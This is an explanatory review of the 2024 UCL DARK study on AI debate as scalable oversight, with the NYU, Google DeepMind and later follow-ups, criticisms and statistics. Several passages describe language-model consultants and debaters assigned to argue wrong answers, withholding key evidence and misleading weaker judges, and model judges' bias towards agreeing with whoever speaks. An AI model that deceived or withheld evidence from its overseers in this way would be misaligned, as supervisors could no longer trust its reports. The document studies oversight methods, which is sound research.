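# How the UCL DARK debate study of 2024 was received, criticised and followed up

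## What the 2024 study did and what it claimed

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using large language models (LLMs) as debaters. They reported that judges who had not read a story answered questions about it more accurately after a debate, and more accurately still when the debaters were more persuasive. The second result is surprising because a more persuasive debater might just be better at deceiving the judge.

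### Scalable oversight and the debate proposal

Developers shape the behaviour of language models largely through human judgement. People write or rate answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that people rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight means methods that let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are.

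In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the last point in dispute, not everything about both places, so a short debate can stand in for a very large tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can verify single answers to problems in the class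 NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger.

Irving and colleagues' proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regarded this as an empirical matter and offered one small experiment, in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues thought that debate in general needed a similar constraint, with debaters able to reveal parts of a body of evidence too large for the judge but unable to falsify those parts.

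### Who carried out the 2024 study

The paper has ten authors from several institutions. Akbir Khan led the project at University College London (UCL), and Laura Ruis, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel were also affiliated with UCL. The code is in the repository of the UCL DARK Lab (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge). John Hughes, who ran the experiments with model judges, came from the company Speechmatics and from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Dan Valentine, also of MATS, ran the human trial. The other four authors, Kshitij Sachan, Ansh Radhakrishnan, Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, all listed Anthropic as an affiliation. Sachan also listed Redwood Research and Perez also listed FAR AI, both AI safety research organisations. Khan and colleagues posted the first version on 9 February 2024 and the last revision on 25 July.

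### The experiment

A test of debate needs debaters who are in some sense stronger than the judge. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters an advantage by letting them read a story that the judge could not. Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University had introduced this design in 2023, mainly with human debaters. The design creates an information asymmetry, as opposed to a capability asymmetry, in which the debaters have the same information as the judge but are stronger models.

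The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long English texts. People who had read a whole text wrote and checked the questions, and annotators working under tight time limits could answer only half of them. Khan and colleagues used only the dataset's science-fiction stories, which judges were unlikely to know already. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, and their median length is about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds had answered it correctly. Of the four possible answers, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that readers had picked as the best distractor, so a judge who guesses scores 50% on average. The filters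 give each question a clear right answer and a wrong answer with enough support in the story to be arguable, and they also limit the test to disputes that a text can settle.

In the debate protocol, two models each receive the story, the question and a different answer to defend. Their prompts are nearly identical apart from the assigned answer, and neither reveals which answer is correct. The debate runs for three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time in each. They give an opening statement in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and write a rebuttal in the third. Each argument is limited to 150 words, which caps the transcript at 900. The cap matters because model judges favored longer arguments, even when those arguments were worse.

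Verified quotes give the judge, who cannot see the story, some evidence of what it says. When a debater quotes a passage, software checks whether the quote exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees matching quotes marked as verified and all others marked as unverified, and is told to distrust the unverified ones. Model judges needed firm instructions to do this because, with the early prompts, they accepted invented quotes as readily as real ones.

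In one of the published transcripts, a debater who had read the story pointed out that the opponent's quote came from the wrong scene. A quote check would have missed this, because it can only establish that the words occur in the story. The question was who a character called Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she goes on a hike with her friend Eddie. The correct answer said they look for uranium, find none and have lunch, while the wrong one said he teaches her all about isotopes on the way. The debater for the wrong answer quoted Eddie's explanation of how an atomic pile makes isotopes. The opponent replied that this conversation takes place later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The human judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

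Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The assigned answer is correct half the time. The judge questions the consultant between rounds, then decides whether to believe it. Consultants get 300 words per argument so that the judge reads about as much as in a debate. Human judges saw both protocols in a static form, where they read a finished transcript, and an interactive form, where they asked their own questions. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant.

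Another transcript shows the weakness of consultancy. The question was why nobody in a small town has heard of a man called Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star, but the consultant had to argue that he was in the area under a false name, and quoted townspeople who did not know him. When the judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, the consultant answered that nothing in the text showed the townspeople were aware of this. The consultant left out the story's line about "visiting every habitable star system from our home near Canopus", and the judge had no way of knowing it was there.

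The study made its debaters more persuasive with a procedure called best-of-N, setting N to 16 for the main results. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, read each candidate beside a stock reply in which the opponent simply insisted it was right, and estimated how likely it was to side with the candidate. The highest-scoring argument went into the debate. The scoring model was not given the correct answer, and the procedure required no training, so best-of-N is a substitute for the self-play training proposed in 2018 that takes less compute.

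### Results

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. The model judge in these figures is GPT-4-Turbo.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | no test | 92.5% |

Khan and colleagues hired 30 people through an annotation company for the human trial and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with one another and for the quality of their written explanations. They did not select on accuracy because a supervisor without the right answers could not do so. The final test had 47 questions and produced 953 judgements. Debate beat consultancy clearly in the static form (p = 0.001) and more narrowly in the interactive form (p = 0.048). Letting judges ask questions did not improve their accuracy in debates,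 which surprised the experimenters. The 60% for unaided people is less directly comparable than the other two figures because it comes from a separate run on 24 questions.

People could also tell fairly well when to trust their own verdicts. They rated their confidence in each answer, and when Khan and colleagues excluded static-debate verdicts below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%.

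The model judge scored 92.5% with the story and 48% with neither the story nor any arguments, a gap of 44.5 percentage points. Debate raised its score to 75.6%, closing about 62% of that gap, while consultancy added 6 points and closed about 13%. These scores come from the same 47 questions, and a result near 76% on so few questions has a standard error of roughly six points. A repeat on 400 questions, in which debate closed 60% of the gap, is better evidence.

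A similar calculation for the human judges would overstate how well debate worked. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had the story. They cite the 89% that annotators with the text scored on QuALITY's hard questions, but treat it as a lower bound because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Judges scored 88% with debate, so they probably fell short of what readers of the story would score by more than one percentage point.

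The experimenters read all 161 wrong verdicts in the human test. Judges had erred in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In about three quarters of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the crucial evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, as in the Gorka case. In two thirds of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen quotes badly. If that diagnosis is right, more skilled debaters should lead to more accurate verdicts.

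### Persuasiveness and truth

Khan and colleagues defined a debater's persuasiveness as how often it wins the judge's vote, averaged over arguing both sides of each question. Persuasiveness can be measured without knowing the right answers, so a developer could reward debaters for winning even in the situation scalable oversight is meant for, where nobody has those answers. Khan and colleagues wanted to find out whether doing this would make the judge's verdicts more accurate.

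They built 20 debaters out of four language models, varying the number of candidate arguments and in some cases adding a step in which a model criticised and revised a draft. The debaters met in a tournament of 40 pairings over 291 questions, with each pair arguing both sides. From the win rates Khan and colleagues computed Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the formula predicts that the first will win this share of their debates:

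win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The ratings are chosen to minimise the squared error between predicted and observed win rates. Two debaters with equal ratings are each predicted to win half of their debates against each other. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 across the model judges, on a scale where Claude 2.1 without any selection of arguments is set at zero. GPT-4-Turbo is therefore predicted to win about 69% of debates between the two, since 1/(1 + 10^(−141/400)) ≈ 0.69.

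Khan and colleagues then gave each debater two ratings, one for debates in which it had the correct answer and one for debates in which it had the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive with the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. To see how this affected the judge's accuracy, they had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Because the two sides were equally skilled, the verdict depended on how much easier the correct answer was to defend. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's Elo rating for three different model judges, including two that had not been used to select the arguments.

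In consultancy, by contrast, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. This is partly arithmetic, since a consultant who always convinced the judge would be arguing for the right answer only half the time, leaving accuracy at 50%. Selection also helped consultants more when they were arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because models trained on human feedback already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so they have more room to improve on the false ones. The paper's central claim is that optimising for persuasion made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate when there was no opponent.

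Human judges provided weaker evidence for the claim. In a further run of 519 judgements, which also covered consultancies, Khan and colleagues had two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60, each argue against a copy of itself. People judged these debates less accurately than those with GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was almost the same for both weaker debaters, despite the 139-point gap in ratings, which suggests that people and models do not find the same things persuasive. Khan and colleagues describe the tournament as "weak evidence" that debate between ideal players would bring out the truth. It covers one dataset, and they report in an appendix that debate had no general benefit on tasks where judge and debaters had the same information.

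The paper won a Best Paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), as the conference's page for the talk by Khan and colleagues confirms. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024) lists ten such awards. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* presented the result to a wider public as Anthropic's work and reported the 76% and 54% accuracy figures for model judges. It also described the debaters as "trained specifically to be persuasive", although their added persuasiveness in the main experiment came from picking the best of 16 drafts.

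## Human debaters, AI debaters and the choice of comparison

Khan and colleagues took the hidden story and the comparison with consultancy from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) at New York University (NYU) had published three months earlier. In that study, judges did better with debate than with consultancy when people argued the cases, but about equally well with both when GPT-4 argued them. Khan and colleagues then found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters. The size of that advantage depends on the consultant as well as the debaters, because judges do better with consultancy when the consultant lies badly.

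### The New York University experiment

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They completed 413 sessions on hard QuALITY questions between February and August 2023. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quote would rarely be enough to answer them.

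The judge began each session by giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that the judge and the debaters took turns. A speech could run to 750 characters, of which 250 could be verified quotes, and a consultant got double both limits. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Michael and colleagues ranked the judges by this score:

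score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and leaves at once scores −1. After continuing twice, a judge who is 90% sure of the correct answer scores about −0.25, and one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging a session until they have seen most of the story.

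People judged every session. Their accuracy depended on who was arguing:

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

Debates between people were also quicker, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for human consultancies. They were the only setting with an average score better than −1. In the other three, judges usually picked the correct answer, but they lost points for extra rounds and were sometimes confidently wrong. On average, they would have scored better by answering 50% at the start.

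The 10-point advantage for human debate has a p-value of 0.04. habryka (2023) shared the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in *Debate helps supervise human experts*, and a reader in the discussion objected that the samples were small and that only one pair of the four settings differed significantly. Julian Michael replied that the team had expected a difference in that pair and had not corrected for multiple tests. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, since a rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points.

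Michael and colleagues ran two checks of their own. The sessions were not independent, since several could concern the same story or question, but judges' results varied about as much within a story or question as they did overall. The other check was a logistic model that allowed for differences between judges:

P(correct) = σ(β₀ + β(setting) + judge's general skill + judge's skill in that setting)

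The function σ turns any number into a probability. With human debate as the reference, β₀ was 1.8, and consultancy lowered the sum by 0.7. For an average judge, that means about 86% accuracy in debate and 75% in consultancy. The difference remained significant, though barely (p = 0.0487). The model addresses the worry that better judges happened to get the debates, but not the effect of practice. The team developed the consultancy setting only in June 2023, after some participants had been judging human debates for months.

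### Why GPT-4 showed no gap in 2023

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Refusing to answer questions would not have helped them, because the judge knew which answer they were defending and would have taken silence as a sign of guilt. GPT-4 was much worse at fooling judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell the model was dishonest when they caught it in a clumsy lie, but that an honest consultant could never fully clear itself of suspicion. If half the consultants were honest, judges sided with GPT-4 only about 44% of the time.

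GPT-4 was a poor debater too. It quoted about 127 characters of new text per round of debate, compared with 362 for human debaters. About 35% of its quoted text repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for humans. Judges also rated it much lower for engaging with the opponent's arguments. Weak AI performance therefore narrowed the gap between the two protocols by making debates less informative and deception in consultancies easier to detect.

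Khan and colleagues worked on these weaknesses. They found that their models often conceded when arguing for the wrong answer, and they revised the prompts to reduce this. Rewording even a small part of the consultant's prompt produced concessions on an extra 3% of questions. They also told debaters in the prompt that repeating quotes gave no advantage. For the main test, they added best-of-16 selection.

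Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy even before they introduced the selection step, which suggests that selection does not explain the gap. In their first trial with human judges, in November 2023, they used a 32,000-token version of GPT-4, as Michael and colleagues had, and took its arguments without any selection. That trial had 32 questions and 567 judgements. Debate also beat consultancy in every later trial that included both. Judge accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, although the models, prompts and word limits changed.

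Better prompts are therefore a more likely explanation than best-of-16, but the number of rounds or chance could also explain the difference. The NYU judges could question a consultant for as long as they liked, and averaged 4.2 rounds with GPT-4, while Khan and colleagues fixed the number at three. In Khan and colleagues' tests with model judges, going up to six rounds made consultancy more accurate but did not help debate. As for chance, the NYU study had 87 AI debates and 76 AI consultancies, and the 95% interval for its result runs from roughly 15 points in favour of consultancy to 10 points in favour of debate. A true advantage for debate like the 10 points that Khan and colleagues found with human judges is at the edge of that range, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

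### What went wrong when judges were wrong

Both teams read the sessions in which human judges had chosen the wrong answer and labelled each with one or more causes. The NYU percentages cover only sessions with human debaters and consultants, and are based on about 25 failures each for debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues had 161 failures in total.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | NYU consultancies | NYU debates | Khan et al. consultancies | Khan et al. debates |
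|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | n/a | 74% | n/a |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge missed something clear | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Honest side did not answer the opponent | 0% | 21% | n/a | 26% |

With both people and models, consultancies failed mainly because the consultant withheld evidence, and debates failed mainly because the honest debater did not find or use it. NYU judges also ended a quarter of the failed debates after one round, before either side could answer the other, a mistake that a fixed number of rounds prevents.

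Michael and colleagues expected debate to improve with more skilled debaters and consultancy to get worse, since skill would help honest debaters find evidence and help dishonest consultants hide it. In their results, replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%, as they expected, but neither change was statistically significant. The argument's weak point is that skill also helps dishonest debaters. They acknowledged that their high accuracy might be partly due to dishonest debaters who missed a winning strategy or gave up too easily. Reading failed debates cannot rule this out, because a missed strategy does not appear in the transcript.

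### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. In both, a person who may be unable to check the answer deals with a single expert that gains by sounding right. Consultancy also makes the expert argue for a wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues noted that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more often.

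The choice of one half has a large effect on the result. Let r be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the correct answer, h the judge's accuracy in those cases, and d the judge's accuracy in the rest. Then:

judge accuracy = r × h + (1 − r) × d

A judge who always believes the consultant has h = 100% and d = 0%, so the judge's accuracy is r. When the experimenter assigns sides evenly, that is 50%. If the consultant picks its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge scores 90%, slightly more than human judges scored with debate in either study.

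The NYU judges were less gullible than that. Against human consultants d was 60% and overall accuracy was 74%, so h must have been about 88%. With r at 90%, the formula gives about 85%, close to the 84% the judges reached in human debates. Consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 86% of the time. This assumes that judges would trust consultants as much as they did in the experiment, and that a consultant would defend its own mistakes as skilfully as people defended the wrong answers they were assigned.

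There is still a good reason to assign sides, because a supervisor most needs help when the expert is wrong. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the NYU judges were right 60% of the time, compared with 84% in debates, where someone always defends a wrong answer. Consultancy with assigned sides is a reasonable stress test for a model that might mislead people, but a poor estimate of how much accuracy a developer would lose by not using debate when the model is usually right. A later Google DeepMind experiment let consultants choose their own side.

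With a model as judge, consultancy is an even easier baseline for debate to beat. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported that GPT-4-Turbo, used as a judge without fine-tuning, sided with the consultant in 72% of cases, even before they had trained the consultant to persuade. When half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, this much agreement limits accuracy. Even a judge that believed every honest consultant would have to believe 44% of the dishonest ones to reach 72% agreement, which caps its accuracy at 78%. At 90% agreement, the cap would be 60%.

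GPT-4-Turbo was also the main model judge for Khan and colleagues, and it did far worse than human judges in consultancy. Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised its accuracy by 4 points in debates but slightly lowered it in consultancies. Repeated votes can cancel random errors but not a consistent tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. The model judge's 22-point gap between debate and consultancy therefore partly reflects this tendency, and the 10-point gap for human judges is the safer guide to how much an opposing debater helps. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge to reduce the problem and built tougher versions of consultancy.

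### Can model judges stand in for people?

Human trials are slow and expensive, so most experiments on debate use models as judges. Khan and colleagues had already found that human judges were underconfident in their verdicts on debates, whereas model judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, even when it was more than 98% confident.

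Carro, Mester and colleagues compared people and models more directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In the true statement, the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. In the false one, it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The debates used no hidden text or verified quotes.

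Each participant first said whether they believed a broader claim, such as that supersonic aircraft exist. They chose between the two specific statements, read one debate or consultancy, and then, in the main comparison, chose again. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that roughly half the participants started with the false broader belief. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507, across five versions of the experiment.

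Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who read a consultancy, it fell from 51% to 49%. With samples of this size, the final scores are too close to show that debate beats consultancy, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. The changes of mind are more informative. After a debate, about 35% of people who had been wrong switched to the correct answer, and about 11% of those who had been right switched away from it. After a consultancy, the figures were about 41% and 44%. Consultancy therefore changed many answers without making them more accurate overall, and it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

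Models judged debates from the same set. These are their results when Carro and colleagues had not prompted them with any prior belief:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

The changes were statistically significant only for people, GPT-5.2 and the small open model Gemma-3-4B. The models gained less than people, but most had little left to gain. They probably knew many of the facts from their training data, and all except Gemma-3-4B were still far more accurate than people after the debate. Carro and colleagues think this explains why their model judges did not benefit as Khan and colleagues' judges had. A model that has not seen the story starts near 50% accuracy and has to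 learn from the debaters.

Carro and colleagues also tried to give the models mistaken beliefs by telling them in the prompt to hold the false broader claim. Claude Sonnet 4 then fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. People who held the false claim rose from 20% to 44%. It is hard to say how much the models' results reflect belief, because the prompt told them both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model that stayed wrong may simply have been following the first instruction.

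When the judge cannot see the story, both people and GPT-4-Turbo judge better with debate than with consultancy. A model judge can therefore be useful in that setting for comparing protocols, but not for estimating how much debate would help people. A model judge that already knows the facts is unlike a supervisor who needs the debate, so a null result with such a judge is weak evidence about whether debate would help a person.

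## Does the result depend on text hidden from the judge?

The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment lacked only the story. People who supervise a more capable system may instead see all the relevant material and still be unable to follow the reasoning. A verified quote supplies a missing fact, but it helps much less when a judge can see a whole physics problem and cannot tell which of two derivations is valid. When researchers stopped hiding text from the judge, debate usually helped little or not at all, though a few later experiments found clearer gains under particular conditions.

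### The criticism of February 2024

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised this point in an online discussion soon after the paper appeared. Greenblatt liked the paper but thought its abstract overstated the result. The abstract stated that debate consistently helps people and models answer questions, without adding that the evidence came from one dataset and from debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges. Greenblatt also understood that debate had failed on other tasks, so wanted readers to treat the paper as a report of one case where debate works well. Greenblatt thought a more natural test would use something like physics questions, with a notably weaker model as judge, and compare debate with the judge's own attempt at the problem.

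Another reader objected that "leads to" in the title suggests a general law. People working on AI governance who read only the title, this reader argued, might conclude that persuasive AI is good for truth. The reader proposed "led to" instead. Greenblatt did not object to the title, because titles, unlike abstracts, have little room for caveats.

Khan and colleagues agreed to qualify the abstract. Their revision of 25 July 2024 names QuALITY in the sentence that gives the accuracy figures, and describes the judges as lacking the information but "otherwise as capable". The abstract in the conference proceedings has neither qualification. It discloses that the experts have information the judges lack, but a reader could still think the judges are weaker models in other respects too. The title is the same in both versions.

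### Evidence in the paper's own appendices

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of quotes by giving a GPT-4-Turbo judge three kinds of transcript: arguments without quotes, quotes without arguments, and both together. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was less accurate without quotes and much more accurate with quotes alone than with the full transcripts. The unquoted text gave the side with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in the main experiment because people find them more natural to read. In a survey midway through the trials with human judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they also relied mostly on quotes when deciding.

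Debate in this experiment, then, worked largely by finding the right passages and showing them to the judge. The opponent still mattered, because a consultant arguing alone could quote the story but leave out the crucial passage. Supplying that passage helps only if the judge does not already have it.

Before settling on QuALITY, the team had tried tasks with no hidden text. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge, it scored lower on nine of ten datasets than the best method that used a single model without debate. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Khan and colleagues expected better results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, but the debaters lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively. They also tried GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2. On tasks such as MMLU, a collection of exam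 questions from many subjects, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than alone.

They suggested that a judge with the same information can fall back on its own knowledge and ignore the transcript, while a weak judge may be unable to weigh the arguments. The debaters were also a problem, because models trained to be honest often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer on MMLU or AQuA, and changing the prompt did not stop them. This happens less on QuALITY because a long story usually contains some passage that seems to support the wrong answer.

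Concessions cannot explain why debate scored badly, since a debater that admits its answer is wrong makes the judge's task easier. They are still a reason to distrust such a test, whatever its result. In the online discussion, the authors gave their negative results little weight because they had spent only a few weeks on these tasks and had not trained any models. One of them also said it would count against debate if GPT-5 debaters failed to improve GPT-4's answers on tasks where GPT-5 alone does much better.

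### Google DeepMind's test on nine tasks

A few months later, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much broader test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three of the tasks, an article was hidden from the judge: QuALITY, BoolQ, and a version of GPQA in which the article explains the answer. In five others, the judge and debaters had the same information, and the questions covered general knowledge, mathematics, formal logic, common falsehoods and graduate-level science. The ninth, MMMU, has college-level questions with images that both the judge and debaters could see.

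Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, so they ranged from much weaker than the debaters to equally capable. Debates had three rounds, and for each turn the debater model picked the most persuasive of four drafts. Most of the prompts followed Khan and colleagues, but Kenton and colleagues paired the correct answer with a random wrong one instead of the most tempting one. Random wrong answers are probably easier for judges to reject unaided, which leaves less room for debate to improve their accuracy.

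Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues did not make much of this, since they considered consultancy with assigned sides a weak baseline. The comparison with a judge who simply answers the question is harder to pass, and there the results split by task:

| Judge | Article hidden: debate compared with no help | Nothing hidden, text only: debate compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
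| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The middle two rows, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, matter most for scalable oversight because these judges were weaker than the debaters but able to follow them. Debate helped them a little or not at all. Of the other two judges, Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. On the image questions, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could act as judge, the difference between debate and no help was not significant either (p = 0.11).

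On the tasks with an article, all four judges did best when they could read it themselves. Even Gemma 7B did better with the full text than with a debate between two stronger models. The QuALITY result therefore extends to other hidden texts and other models, but debate makes up for only part of what the judge loses by not seeing the text.

Kenton and colleagues varied the set-up to see whether they had run debate badly. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, nor did giving the judge worked examples or letting one debater see the other's argument before replying. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering made no difference or made them less accurate, perhaps because weak judges then followed their own reasoning instead of the debaters'. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that the comparison favoured direct answers, because developers train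 and select models to answer questions, and rarely to judge arguments. They suggested training judges for the task.

The result on rounds is awkward for the theory of debate because Irving and colleagues' argument relies on each side exposing the flaws in the other's last statement, and a one-round debate has no replies. If one round works as well as three, any benefit to the judge comes from seeing two opposing cases side by side.

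### When the model chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also addressed the complaint that real systems would not argue for a randomly assigned answer. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. In open debate, one debater does so and the other argues for the other answer. For both, they reused existing sessions. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then kept the consultancies in which its assigned answer matched the one it gave. For debates, they treated the debater with the matching answer as the one that had chosen.

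Judges sided with the model's choice more often in open consultancy than in open debate. This made them slightly more accurate than debate judges when the model had chosen correctly, but much less accurate when it had chosen wrongly. Overall, open consultancy did better than open debate on the hidden-article tasks, and the two were about equal on the other tasks.

A made-up example shows how consultancy can win on average while catching fewer errors. Suppose the model is right on 90% of questions. Consultancy judges are right 95% of the time when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong, while debate judges are right 90% and 45% of the time. Then:

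consultancy: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

debate: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5%

Debate has the lower total, but its judges catch more than twice as many of the model's mistakes. That may matter more for training, because a judge who accepts a wrong answer rewards the model for it. This result is the best evidence for debate in the DeepMind study, and it includes tasks with no hidden text.

### A weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy

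Khan and colleagues' second result, that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, was also weaker outside QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues computed Elo ratings for five debaters from 512 one-round debates, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. All five were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, but this advantage did not grow as clearly with the debater's rating as it had on QuALITY. The judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters on hidden-article tasks, but ratings and accuracy both varied much less on text-only tasks with nothing hidden. Picking the best of four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating as a debater but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called the overall pattern weakly encouraging, and suggested that debaters have more influence on judges who depend on them for information.

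In a footnote, they report learning privately that Khan and colleagues always listed the correct answer first when they showed a debate in only one order. A judge that tends to pick the first answer would seem more accurate than it is in such a test. This does not undermine the main results, because Khan and colleagues showed model judges each debate in both orders and averaged the verdicts, and they randomised the order for human judges. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order throughout and found that adding the reverse order did not significantly change average accuracy.

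### Later tests without hidden text

A New York University team tried to create a large gap in expertise by having people who could not program judge disputes about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes two pilots. Five judges, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' human trial, saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and could search the web. They were right in 8 of 10 debates in each pilot, against 10 of 10 consultancies in the first and 9 of 10 in the second. These differences mean little with so few sessions. Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates concerned a function that seems to convert 8 to base 3, giving 22, but subtracts where it should divide and so returns 222. The team dropped the project because the models were too bad at lying for a fair test. One consultant, defending the claim that "Hello world" contains a sentence starting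 with "I", appealed to the function's "abstract evaluative condition". Claude 3 Opus refused or switched sides when the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on harder questions the debater with the correct answer made mistakes too.

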